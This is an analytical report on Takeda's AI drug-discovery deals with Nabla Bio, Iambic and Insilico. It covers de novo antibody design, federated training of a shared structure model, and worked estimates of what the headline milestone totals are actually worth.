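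BioSpace's *Takeda Makes $1B+ AI Bet With Nabla to Build Out Early Pipeline* describes the double-digit millions as an immediate payment. But companies usually pay research costs as the work proceeds, so Takeda probably paid less than that on signing.

The second agreement is decent evidence that Takeda liked Nabla's work, because Takeda had three years of experience to judge by. It is also much larger than the first. In 2024 Nabla put the combined value of its deals with Takeda, AstraZeneca and Bristol Myers Squibb at more than $550 million, and it could receive almost twice that from the new agreement alone. Surge Biswas, Nabla's chief executive, cited the success of the first program but did not name a drug that came from it.

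### How JAM designs an antibody

An antibody is a Y-shaped protein that the immune system makes to recognize foreign molecules. Loops at the tips of its two arms largely determine what it binds. They touch a patch of the target's surface called the epitope. The choice of epitope matters because an antibody might block a receptor by binding one part of it but have no effect by binding another.

Traditionally, researchers immunize an animal or screen billions of antibody variants, keep those that bind, and improve them over several rounds. These methods often yield antibodies against the same one or two epitopes. With JAM, a scientist chooses the target and the epitope, and the model generates amino-acid sequences for the loops and for a few neighbouring positions that touch the target. It then ranks the designs. Nabla calls this de novo design, or design from scratch, because the model does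 not start from an antibody that already binds the target.

The laboratory orders DNA for the best designs and puts it into hamster cells, which produce the antibodies. Scientists then use an optical sensor to see which ones bind.

Nabla improved an earlier version of JAM by giving it more computing time for each target to reassess its designs before anyone made them. Nabla Bio's *Test-Time Scaling Unlocks a Leap Forward in De Novo Antibody Design* (2025) calls this "introspection" and reports binding rates 20 to 70 times higher than with previous methods.

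### Nabla's published success rates

Nabla Bio's *JAM-2* (2025), a technical report on the model's second version, gives the most detailed results. Nabla tested two formats, VHH-Fcs and full-length antibodies. A VHH-Fc joins a small single-chain binding domain, of a kind first found in camels and llamas, to the stem of an ordinary antibody. A full-length antibody has paired heavy and light chains, and the model has to design loops on both.

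| Test | Designs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 targets, VHH-Fc | 45 per target | 39% bound on average |
| 16 targets, full-length antibody | 45 per target | 18% bound on average |
| 10 targets with 20 chosen epitopes each | About 600 per epitope | For half the targets, binders to 30–70% of epitopes |
| CXCR4 receptor | 736 | 86 bound (11.7%) |
| CXCR7 receptor | 728 | 28 bound (3.8%) |

In the first test, about 280 of 720 VHH-Fcs and 130 of 720 full-length antibodies bound. Each of the 16 targets had at least one binder, although none of the targets closely resembled those in the antibody complexes available for training. The model produced single-digit nanomolar binders for seven targets and picomolar binders for two, which is tight enough for many drugs. Four people finished the work in under four weeks.

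The averages hide large differences between targets. If every full-length design had an 18 percent chance of binding, the chance that all 45 designs for a target would fail would be

(1 − 0.18)^45 ≈ 0.00013,

or about one in 7,500. But on nine of the targets, which Nabla also used to compare JAM-2 with a rival model, the full-length designs produced binders for only five. Some targets are clearly much harder than others, so Takeda cannot assume that 45 designs in one format will be enough for a new one.

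CXCR4 and CXCR7 are G protein-coupled receptors, which sit mostly within the cell membrane and expose little for an antibody to bind. Nabla tested these designs on whole cells that carried the receptors, and its tightest binders had a Kd of 1.4 nanomolar for CXCR4 and 23 nanomolar for CXCR7. The 3.8 percent success rate is well below 39 percent, but 28 binders are a good starting point for a type of target on which traditional methods often fail.

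Nabla also checked whether its antibodies would be practical to develop, and reports that 57 percent met all four of its main criteria: cells made enough of them, and they did not clump, stick to unrelated molecules or have overly greasy surfaces.

An antibody can bind a receptor without changing what the receptor does, and the JAM-2 report did not sort the binders by their effects. Nabla Bio's *De novo design of hundreds of functional GPCR-targeting antibodies* (2025) had done so for an earlier version of the model. Most of the tightest binders to the same two receptors blocked them, and some activated them.

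All the JAM-2 measurements come from Nabla's own laboratory. NanoImaging Services' *Cryo-EM Validates an AI-Designed Antibody* is a partial outside check, although NanoImaging was working with Nabla. The company measured the structure of one JAM-2 design attached to a fragment of mutant KRAS and reported agreement to 0.93 Å, presumably the average distance between designed and measured atoms. This is strong evidence that the model can get a design right in detail, but a single structure cannot confirm the success rates.

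JAM-2 had a higher success rate than the rival model Chai-2 on six of the seven targets for which both companies had designed VHHs. It produced no VHH binders for the seventh, where Chai-2's reported rate was 100 percent. Nabla argues that the form of the target used in the Chai-2 study may have inflated that rate.

Nabla's lead may not last. Naughton's *How to Design Antibodies* lists several companies with high success rates and two open-source tools, BoltzGen and Germinal, with similar performance. General-purpose AI models can now do related work. Anthropic had its Claude models design protein binders for 16 targets, and two independent laboratories found that 354 of the 1,320 designs (27 percent) bound. Such binders can be simpler than antibodies, so the rate is not directly comparable with Nabla's. The result still suggests that Takeda will increasingly be paying Nabla for its laboratory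 and experience as well as its model.

### Why protein drugs need different tools

Antibodies and small molecules can treat the same disease through different targets. In psoriasis, several approved antibodies block the cytokine IL-23 before it reaches a cell. Zasocitinib, a small molecule, blocks TYK2, which relays IL-23's signal inside the cell. An ordinary antibody cannot reach TYK2 because it is about 300 times as heavy as a typical pill's active ingredient and does not readily cross the cell membrane. But its size also lets it cover a broad, flat surface that has no pocket for a small molecule.

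| | Small molecule | Antibody |
|---|---|---|
| Building blocks | Atoms in any stable arrangement that chemists can make | Chains of 20 kinds of amino acid |
| Production | Often a different chemical route for each new core | Cells follow a new DNA sequence |
| Usual binding site | A pocket, inside or outside cells | A surface patch, usually outside cells |
| Common problems | Poor solubility, breakdown by the liver, binding to related proteins | Clumping, stickiness, immune reactions |
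| How patients take it | Often as a pill | By injection or infusion |

JAM produces amino acid sequences, which do not help a chemist design a pill. Enchant's predictions about liver enzymes are of little use for antibodies, because the body breaks antibodies down as it does other proteins. NeuralPLexer is closer to Nabla's field because it can predict the structure of a given complex of several proteins, but it does not design new antibodies.

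The Nabla and Iambic agreements therefore overlap on few projects, though the resulting drugs could still compete for the same patients. Takeda's bowel disease drug Entyvio is an antibody, and Iambic's gastrointestinal programs might produce a pill for some of the people who now take it.

### Insilico Medicine and Weave Bio

The Insilico agreement probably overlaps more with Iambic's, because Insilico is best known for designing small molecules. Insilico Medicine's *Partnership to leverage Pharma.AI platform for novel drug candidates* (2026) describes a search for candidates against promising targets across Takeda's therapeutic areas. Insilico leads discovery until a molecule meets agreed criteria, and Takeda develops the molecules it selects.

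Fierce Biotech's *Insilico keeps partnership sprint apace in $600M biobucks collab with Takeda* (2026) reports a $60 million upfront payment. But Benzinga's *Takeda Makes Fresh AI Drug Discovery Bet With Insilico Medicine* (2026) reports that the $60 million includes project initiation fees, near-term payments and milestones, so Insilico may have to earn part of it.

| Partner | Signed | Main work | Early payments | Headline value |
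|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nabla Bio (second agreement) | October 2025 | Antibodies and other protein drugs | $10–99 million, upfront and for research costs | More than $1 billion |
| Iambic | February 2026 | Small molecules; access to NeuralPLexer | Undisclosed | More than $1.7 billion |
| Insilico Medicine | July 2026 | Drug candidates across Takeda's fields | About $60 million, including some milestones | About $600 million |

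Iambic's deal has the largest headline value, but the deals probably cover different numbers of programs, and a single large sales milestone could account for much of the gap. The figure therefore does not show that Takeda values Iambic's work most. Takeda will be able to compare Iambic and Insilico on how quickly each delivers a candidate, how many compounds each had to make and how many of their candidates it chooses to develop. If the targets are similarly difficult, this would be fairer than comparing either company with an industry average.

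Takeda also uses AI after discovery. In September 2026, Pharmaceutical Business Review's *Takeda, Weave Bio collaborate on AI-driven automation in drug development* reported Takeda's partnership with Weave Bio, whose software helps companies prepare regulatory documents. If the software shortened IND preparation, it could save time on a molecule from any of the three design partners.

### Training a model without sharing the data

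Drugmakers have measured thousands of structures of their own compounds bound to proteins and never published them. The Protein Data Bank has more than 240,000 structures, but only about 10,600 contain an approved or investigational drug, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. Apheris, a Berlin software company, runs this network so that drugmakers can train models on their private structures without giving them to each other.

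The network's first project used OpenFold3, the open co-folding model from Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University. Takeda, Bristol Myers Squibb and Astex joined AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson in October 2025, according to Reuters' *Bristol Myers, Takeda to pool data for AI-based drug discovery* (2025). Each company contributed several thousand structures. Some of the five are direct competitors; for example, Bristol Myers Squibb sells Sotyktu, the psoriasis pill that Takeda's zasocitinib beat.

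The method is called federated training. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes how it worked:

1. Each company converted its structures to a common format, checked them on its own computers and set some aside for testing.
2. Every company started with the same copy of OpenFold3.
3. Each company trained its copy on its own structures for ten steps. A step is one adjustment of the model's parameters, here based on eight batches of data.
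4. Each company sent a central server an update of about 2 gigabytes, which contained model parameters and no structures.
5. The server combined the five updates and returned the improved model, and the companies began another round.

In the simplest form of federated training, where every company has equal weight, the server calculates

θ_new = θ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃ + Δ₄ + Δ₅) / 5.

θ stands for the shared model's parameters, and each Δ is the change that one company's training produced. Suppose a parameter starts at 0.50 and the five companies' changes are +0.04, +0.03, +0.02, +0.02 and −0.01. The average change is +0.02, so all five begin the next round with 0.52. The server does this for each of the model's hundreds of millions of parameters.

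The server has to wait for the slowest company in every round, so a company that takes 24 seconds longer than the others adds 40 minutes over 100 rounds. Each company used 16 Nvidia H100 chips for almost a month, or about 2,400 chip-days across all the companies. Iambic's researchers used about 1,500 chip-days on similar chips to train NeuralPLexer3 from scratch. Joining the project therefore required substantial computing as well as data.

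Even if companies keep their structures in-house, a trained model can sometimes reveal examples it has memorized. Apheris says it runs simulated attacks on the finished models to check that they do not leak confidential information.

### Results on private structures

The five companies trained the model on 20,167 private structures and tested it on another 1,056, according to Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data*.

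| Measure | OpenFold3 before | After federated training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ligand poses | 28.9% | 46.8% |
| High-quality predictions of the contacts between ligand and protein | 35.6% | 52.1% |

The new model placed about 190 more ligands correctly than the old one. Apheris says the new model beat the best public one by about 10 percentage points. It also did better than any version that a single company had trained on its own structures, which suggests that Takeda gained more from training a model with its competitors than it would have from retraining OpenFold3 alone.

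Even after this training, the model got more than half the poses wrong. Co-folding models place 75 percent or more of ligands correctly on the public PoseBusters benchmark, so drugmakers' private structures seem to be much harder. This supports the outside tests, in which accuracy fell sharply on unfamiliar complexes.

### Why Takeda would also license NeuralPLexer

Part of the reason may be that Takeda signed with Iambic only four months after joining the consortium, when it may not yet have known how good the shared model would be.

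The shared model also gives Takeda no advantage over the other four companies, since all five receive it. Iambic can train a custom version of NeuralPLexer for one customer, as it does for Revolution Medicines, but has not said whether the Takeda agreement includes this. Takeda could also gain an advantage by training the consortium's model further on its own data.

A second model can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the first, because a pose is more likely to be right when both models predict it. Suppose each model places half of a set of ligands correctly and their errors are unrelated. Both will be right for 25 percent of the ligands and both wrong for another 25 percent. If they choose the same wrong pose in a fifth of the cases where both are wrong, that adds 5 percent of all ligands. The models will then agree on 30 percent of the ligands and be right about 83 percent of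 those. The real benefit would be smaller, because both models learned largely from the Protein Data Bank and probably share some errors.

NeuralPLexer was also part of a larger agreement, which Tom Miller calls "a combination of both tech deployment and involved drug discovery" in PYMNTS's *Takeda Signs Up to $1.7B Deal to Use Iambic's AI Technology* (2026). Takeda's and Iambic's chemists can use the same software when they discuss a compound in a joint program. If the technology-access payment was small, that convenience and NeuralPLexer's speed might be enough to justify it.

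AbbVie's choices suggest that drugmakers value Iambic's design work separately from its software. AbbVie helped start the OpenFold3 project but still hired Iambic in September 2026, and the reported terms cover drug discovery without mentioning access to NeuralPLexer.

The consortium's results probably make NeuralPLexer less valuable to Takeda than it was in February 2026. Apheris compared the new model with public models and with versions that single companies had trained, so the results do not show whether the new model is better than NeuralPLexer3. Takeda can find out by running NeuralPLexer3 on the private structures it set aside for the consortium's test. If NeuralPLexer3 did no better than the new model, Takeda would have a good argument for a lower price when renewing the licence.

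### What Takeda wants from AI

Takeda's executives mostly talk about speed when they discuss AI. When the company signed the second Nabla agreement, Chris Arendt, its head of research, said that Takeda was "accelerating drug development" with AI. He gave a similar reason for the Iambic agreement but also hoped for a higher probability of success. Neither statement included a measured result, such as the months AI had saved or the number of candidates it had helped produce.

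Hans Bitter, Takeda's head of computational science and data strategy, says in Fierce Biotech's *BMS and Takeda dive into AI data pool* that OpenFold3 "could be transformative" and mentions binding affinities for both small molecules and antibodies. The published results, however, concern predicted structures, not binding affinities. The network's next project, AISB Bind, will train a model to predict how tightly small molecules bind, using affinity measurements and screening data as well as structures.

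Takeda is not one of that project's four founding members, which are AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson. It may prefer Iambic's models for this purpose, or it may not have wanted to share the benefit of its affinity data. If the project succeeds and Takeda does not join later, three of Takeda's partners in the first project will have a tool that it lacks.

### The reorganization and a new research chief

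Takeda had begun narrowing its research before it signed with Iambic. In October 2025 it gave up cell therapy, which led to 137 layoffs, and looked for another company to take over the technology. According to LQ Ventures' *Lucid Diligence Brief*, Takeda would concentrate on small molecules, biologics (drugs such as antibodies that living cells produce) and antibody–drug conjugates. Iambic and Nabla both work within those areas, so the change may have made them more useful to Takeda. The decision also shows that Takeda will drop a whole type of treatment for strategic reasons.

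Julie Kim became Takeda's chief executive in mid-2026, and in September the company announced that Andy Plump, its president of research and development, would retire in June 2027. A Takeda spokesperson called his retirement a personal decision and said the company had planned the transition to "maintain continuity" (Masson, 2026, *Takeda's long-term R&D head announces exit after major pipeline reorganization*). Plump will stay in the job until Takeda finds a successor and then help with the handover.

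Plump's departure matters to partners because he made outside research central to Takeda's strategy. In *Andy Plump, architect of Takeda's R&D overhaul, to retire next year*, Jensen (2026) writes that Plump followed the biotech company Celgene's approach to dealmaking and pushed Takeda to work more closely with young companies. A successor might prefer to do more research in-house, especially now that Takeda has a better structure-prediction model of its own.

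Neither Takeda nor Iambic has announced any change to the joint programs. News reports on Iambic's prospectus still listed Takeda as a partner in October 2026, a month after Takeda announced Plump's retirement. Takeda signed the Insilico agreement early in Kim's tenure, which suggests the new chief executive has not turned against AI partnerships.

The larger risk is that Plump's successor stops a joint program before Takeda has spent much on it. By Paul and colleagues' timings, a program that had only a target in February 2026 would still be moving from hit to lead when Plump retires.

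## How much of a milestone total is usually paid

Takeda would owe most of the $1.7 billion only if new drugs reached the market and sold well. Drugmakers have signed many similar deals, and the amounts paid under them give a rough idea of how much Iambic can expect.

### What drugmakers pay on signing

Drugmakers pay a small part of a deal's headline value upfront. J.P. Morgan's *Q2 2026 Biopharma Licensing and Venture Report* (2026) puts upfront cash at 6 percent of the total value of licensing deals in the first half of 2026, down from 13 percent in 2019 and 7 percent in 2025. The share was still 6 percent through September, when the year's deals had reached $221 billion, according to J.P. Morgan.

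The upfront share is lower for deals that start before human trials. Goodwin's *2025 Year in Review* (2026), which draws on the law firm's own database, gives a median of 3.7 percent for 2025. Development milestones made up 33 percent and sales milestones 64 percent.

If 3.7 percent of its total value were paid upfront, a deal with $1.7 billion in milestones would include an upfront payment of about $65 million. This is close to the $62 million median that J.P. Morgan reports for discovery-stage deals by the largest drugmakers in early 2026. That median covers only disclosed payments, and companies are more likely to disclose large ones. Iambic did not disclose its upfront payment, so the actual amount may well be lower.

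### What happens to the rest

The best evidence on later payments comes from SRS Acquiom, a firm that represents the former shareholders of acquired companies. BioSpace's *Just 9.5% of Life Sciences M&A Milestones Have Been Paid Since 2008* summarizes the firm's 2025 study of 342 acquisitions. Buyers had paid $9 billion of a possible $95.1 billion, but many of the milestones were not yet due. Among drug companies, buyers had paid $6.5 billion of the $34.8 billion due by mid-2025, or 19 percent.

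Most of that money came from a few deals. According to Fierce Biotech's *Average biopharma biobucks decline, while upfront deal payments rise*, sellers had collected nothing in 45 percent of the 128 drug company acquisitions with at least one milestone due, and at least three-quarters of the possible total in only 5 percent. They had met 136 of 609 milestones, or 22 percent, down from 34 percent in the 2021 study.

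Early milestones are easier to meet. In the 2019 study, sellers met 60 percent of preclinical milestones but only 29 percent of Phase 3 milestones, according to Born2Invest's *Biotechs receive one-third of the milestone payments provided for in licensing agreements*.

Nineteen percent of $1.7 billion is $323 million, but that is probably too high an estimate for Iambic. An acquired company usually has a drug already, while some of Takeda's joint programs with Iambic may have started with only a target. The 19 percent also excludes milestones that are not yet due, many of which depend on sales.

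### Earlier AI partnerships

Exscientia, Recursion and Isomorphic Labs all signed large AI partnerships before Iambic did. The payments received are the running totals that Recursion (2026) published in August 2026, minus the upfront payments. Recursion bought Exscientia in 2024 and now runs Exscientia's partnership with Sanofi.

| Partnership | Upfront | Maximum milestones | Milestones received | Programs |
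|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exscientia and Sanofi, January 2022 | $100 million | $5.2 billion | $34 million | Sanofi has accepted 5 of up to 15 |
| Recursion and Roche/Genentech, December 2021 | $150 million | About $12 billion | $66 million | Partners have started 2 of up to 40 |
| Isomorphic Labs and Eli Lilly, January 2024 | $45 million | $1.7 billion | Undisclosed | None known to be in trials |
| Isomorphic Labs and Novartis, January 2024 | $37.5 million | $1.2 billion | Undisclosed | None known to be in trials; Novartis added up to three |

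The upfront payments equal between 1.3 and 3.1 percent of the maximum milestones. The same range would give Iambic $21 million to $53 million.

Exscientia's agreement is the closest match to Iambic's, because it covers small molecules for cancer and immune diseases. Recursion reported that Sanofi had paid five program milestones by February 2026. The average was about $7 million each. Six months later, more than four years after the deal began, Recursion still described the choice of a development candidate as an upcoming milestone. The Biotech Times' *Recursion raises $200m, reports FAP and cancer trial updates* (2026) mentions a further Sanofi milestone in October, which the table leaves out. Recursion has not said how many programs Sanofi dropped.

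Roche and its subsidiary Genentech hired Recursion mainly to find new drug targets. Recursion switches off genes in human cells, photographs the results and uses AI to map which genes have similar effects. Of the $66 million Recursion has earned, $60 million was for two such maps, one of nerve cells and one of microglia, the brain's immune cells. The partners have started one program in gastrointestinal cancer and, in August 2026, one in neuroscience. Each program could earn Recursion more than $300 million, so about 95 percent of the $12 billion depends on programs that do not yet exist.

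Isomorphic's deal with Lilly has the same $1.7 billion in milestones as Iambic's deal with Takeda. Isomorphic belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and does not publish what its partners have paid. It had not disclosed a drug in human trials by mid-2026, according to the software vendor IntuitionLabs. The Lilly deal was less than three years old at that point, so this is not evidence of failure. Novartis expanded its own agreement with Isomorphic in February 2025 on the same financial terms, which Dubach takes as a sign that Novartis's scientists liked the early results.

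### Exscientia and Recursion as public companies

Exscientia's and Recursion's shareholders lost roughly 80 percent from the companies' stock market debuts, based on Bell's figures, despite the companies' large partnerships. Recursion bought Exscientia for $688 million in shares, according to IntuitionLabs, though one of Exscientia's partnerships had a headline value more than seven times that amount.

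Disappointing drugs were part of the reason. Exscientia stopped a cancer program after a competitor's results suggested the approach had little effect, and Recursion reported limited efficacy for REC-994, according to the review *AI in Drug Discovery*. Recursion dropped REC-994 and two other programs in May 2025.

Partners' payments also cover little of Recursion's spending. In the second quarter of 2026, the company had revenue of $7.7 million and a net loss of $131 million. But it raised $200 million in October and expects its cash to last into 2029.

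### Success rates by phase

Iambic's chance of earning its later milestones depends mostly on how often drugs succeed in trials. The table combines Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) with two studies of AI drugs. One is Jayatunga and colleagues' *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), and the other is an IQVIA Institute analysis that Roland describes in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (2026).

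| Stage | All drugs, 2014–2023 (Citeline) | AI-discovered drugs (Jayatunga and colleagues) | AI-enabled programs at small companies (IQVIA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 47.3% | 21 of 24 (88%) | 75% |
| Phase 2 | 28.0% | 4 of 10 (40%) | Similar to other small companies |
| Phase 3 | 55.0% | – | Too few to analyze |
| Regulatory review | 91.8% | – | – |
| Phase 1 to approval | 6.7% | – | – |

Citeline counts each pairing of a drug and a disease separately, so a drug tested in four cancers and approved for one counts as one success and three failures. In *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) instead counted first approvals per drug and found an average success rate of 14.3 percent for large drugmakers. The 6.7 percent figure may therefore be too low for a milestone that Takeda would owe on a drug's first approval.

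The common claim that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered drugs pass Phase 1 comes from those 24 drugs. The 95 percent confidence interval is 68 to 97 percent, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap with Citeline's 47.3 percent. For Phase 2 the interval is 12 to 74 percent, so wide that we can infer almost nothing from it about whether AI helps.

The 24 drugs may also have been easier to get through Phase 1. The sample could include existing drugs that AI had matched to a new disease, according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*. Such drugs have often already been tested for safety in people. Bender and colleagues, cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, say that most AI programs use established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely.

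Companies also partly decide what counts as success, because a drug usually passes Phase 1 when its owner chooses to continue developing it. A startup with one or two drugs has more reason to continue than a drugmaker with dozens. IQVIA accounted for this by comparing AI-enabled programs with others at companies of similar size, and still found that the AI-enabled programs did substantially better in Phase 1. IQVIA's analysis is the better evidence, although its sample was also small.

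A higher Phase 1 success rate would fit the use of AI to design molecules, since a drug's safety and how the body handles it depend heavily on the molecule. Success in Phase 2 also depends on the target. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports, for example, that Verge Genomics used AI to identify a treatment for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug did not get beyond an early trial.

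Rentosertib, from Takeda's partner Insilico Medicine, is a more encouraging case. Insilico used AI both to choose the target, a kinase called TNIK, and to design the molecule, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. The review *Redefining drug discovery* reports that in a Phase 2a trial of 71 patients at 21 sites in China, patients tolerated the drug well and the benefit increased with the dose. Insilico gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial on 9 September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if the trial goes well.

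### An expected value for $1.7 billion

Morrison Foerster's *M&A Annual Review 2025* describes a 2025 ruling against a buyer that had dropped a drug program with up to $800 million in possible payments. The court set damages by multiplying each milestone payment by the chance of earning it. The same method can give a rough value for Takeda's milestones.

Takeda and Iambic have not published the number of programs or the milestone schedule, so this calculation rests on assumptions:

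- There are five programs, each with $340 million in milestones, and all start with only a target.
- Sales milestones make up about two-thirds of the total, as in Goodwin's data. Early milestones are $5 million to $15 million per program, in line with Sanofi's payments.
- Half of the programs produce a candidate, and 70 percent of candidates enter trials, which is close to the rates in Paul and colleagues' model. Citeline's rates apply after that.
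- One approved drug in four sells well enough to earn its sales milestones.
- Each program takes three years to reach its first patient, then follows Paul and colleagues' timings.
- The discount rate is 11 percent a year, as in the earlier examples.

The chance that a program leads to an approved drug is then

0.50 × 0.70 × 0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 = 0.0234,

or about one in 43. In the table, the amount times the chance gives the expected payment, and the expected payment times the discount factor gives its value today. Amounts are in millions of dollars for all five programs together.

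| Event | Amount | Chance | Expected payment | Year | Discount factor | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate chosen | 25 | 50% | 12.5 | 2 | 0.812 | 10.1 |
| First patient in Phase 1 | 50 | 35% | 17.5 | 3 | 0.731 | 12.8 |
| First patient in Phase 2 | 75 | 16.56% | 12.4 | 4.5 | 0.625 | 7.8 |
| First patient in Phase 3 | 125 | 4.64% | 5.8 | 7 | 0.482 | 2.8 |
| Approval | 300 | 2.34% | 7.0 | 11 | 0.317 | 2.2 |
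| Sales targets | 1,125 | 0.59% | 6.6 | 15 | 0.209 | 1.4 |
| Total | 1,700 | | 61.8 | | | 37.1 |

On these assumptions, the headline total of $1.7 billion is worth about $37 million today, or roughly 2 percent of its face value. The first two milestones account for more than 60 percent of that $37 million, though they are only 4 percent of the headline total. The sales milestones are two-thirds of the headline total but add just $1.4 million.

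Other assumptions give different answers:

| Change | Value today |
|---|---|
| None | $37 million |
| 75% of drugs pass Phase 1 | $45 million |
| 75% pass Phase 1 and 40% pass Phase 2 | $50 million |
| Programs take 5.5 years to reach the first patient | $29 million |
| No discount for time | $62 million |
| Larger early milestones | $64 million |
| Larger early milestones, 75% pass Phase 1 and 40% pass Phase 2 | $89 million |
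| Milestones only for approval and sales | $4 million |

The payment schedule affects the estimate more than the success rates do. The rows with larger early milestones use the averages for company acquisitions in SRS Acquiom's *Life Sciences*: $26 million at the end of preclinical testing, $42 million after Phase 1, $51 million after Phase 2 and $52 million after Phase 3. The rest of each program's $340 million depends on sales. Using the larger early milestones alone adds $27 million, while using a Phase 1 success rate of 75 percent adds $8 million.

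If the total stays at $1.7 billion, the number of programs doesn't change the expected value, because each program's share shrinks as the number grows, but it does change the risk. If the programs succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one approval is 11 percent with five programs and 21 percent with ten.

Earlier partnerships suggest that $37 million is not too pessimistic. In the calculation, Takeda pays about $42 million in the first four and a half years, or 2.5 percent of the total. Over a similar period, Exscientia's and Recursion's partners paid less than 0.7 percent of their maximum milestones. But Iambic could earn much more if Takeda handed over programs that already had promising compounds. If all five had a candidate ready for preclinical testing, for example, every later payment would be twice as likely and would probably arrive sooner.

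### What the milestone total leaves out

Companies that sign such deals argue that milestones are only part of the return. Recursion says its partnerships help pay for its platform, give it access to large drugmakers' insights and could bring royalties on drugs for diseases it would not pursue alone. The company says it had earned more than $500 million in upfront and milestone payments from all its partners by late 2025 (Recursion, 2025). That is a large sum for a company with no drug on the market, though a small part of the deals' headline values.

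Royalties could be worth more to Iambic than the late milestones. Goodwin's median rates for early-stage deals run from 4.5 percent on the lowest tier of sales to 8 percent on the highest. Suppose Iambic received 6 percent and each approved drug sold $1 billion a year for ten years. At 11 percent, ten annual payments of $60 million are worth 5.89 times one payment at the time of approval. For five programs, the royalties would be worth

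$60 million × 5.89 × 0.317 × 0.0234 × 5 = $13 million

today, compared with $3.6 million for the approval and sales milestones together.

Data are harder to value. Recursion is combining its cell images with Genentech's measurements of gene activity, and it says it can reuse the maps of brain cells to look for other targets. Iambic could benefit similarly if its contract lets it train its models on results from Takeda's programs.

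A well-known partner can also help a young company raise money and find other customers. Iambic signed a deal with AbbVie and went public within nine months of the Takeda announcement, although its cancer drug and new models probably also helped. The benefit may not last, since shares in Exscientia and Recursion fell while the companies had Sanofi and Roche as partners.

The payments that do not depend on success may be worth the most. If Takeda paid $62 million upfront, the median for the largest drugmakers, Iambic received more on signing than the base estimate for its milestones and royalties combined. Even $21 million, the low end of the range from the earlier AI partnerships, would be more than half the estimated value of the milestones. Iambic also receives research funding and a fee for NeuralPLexer.
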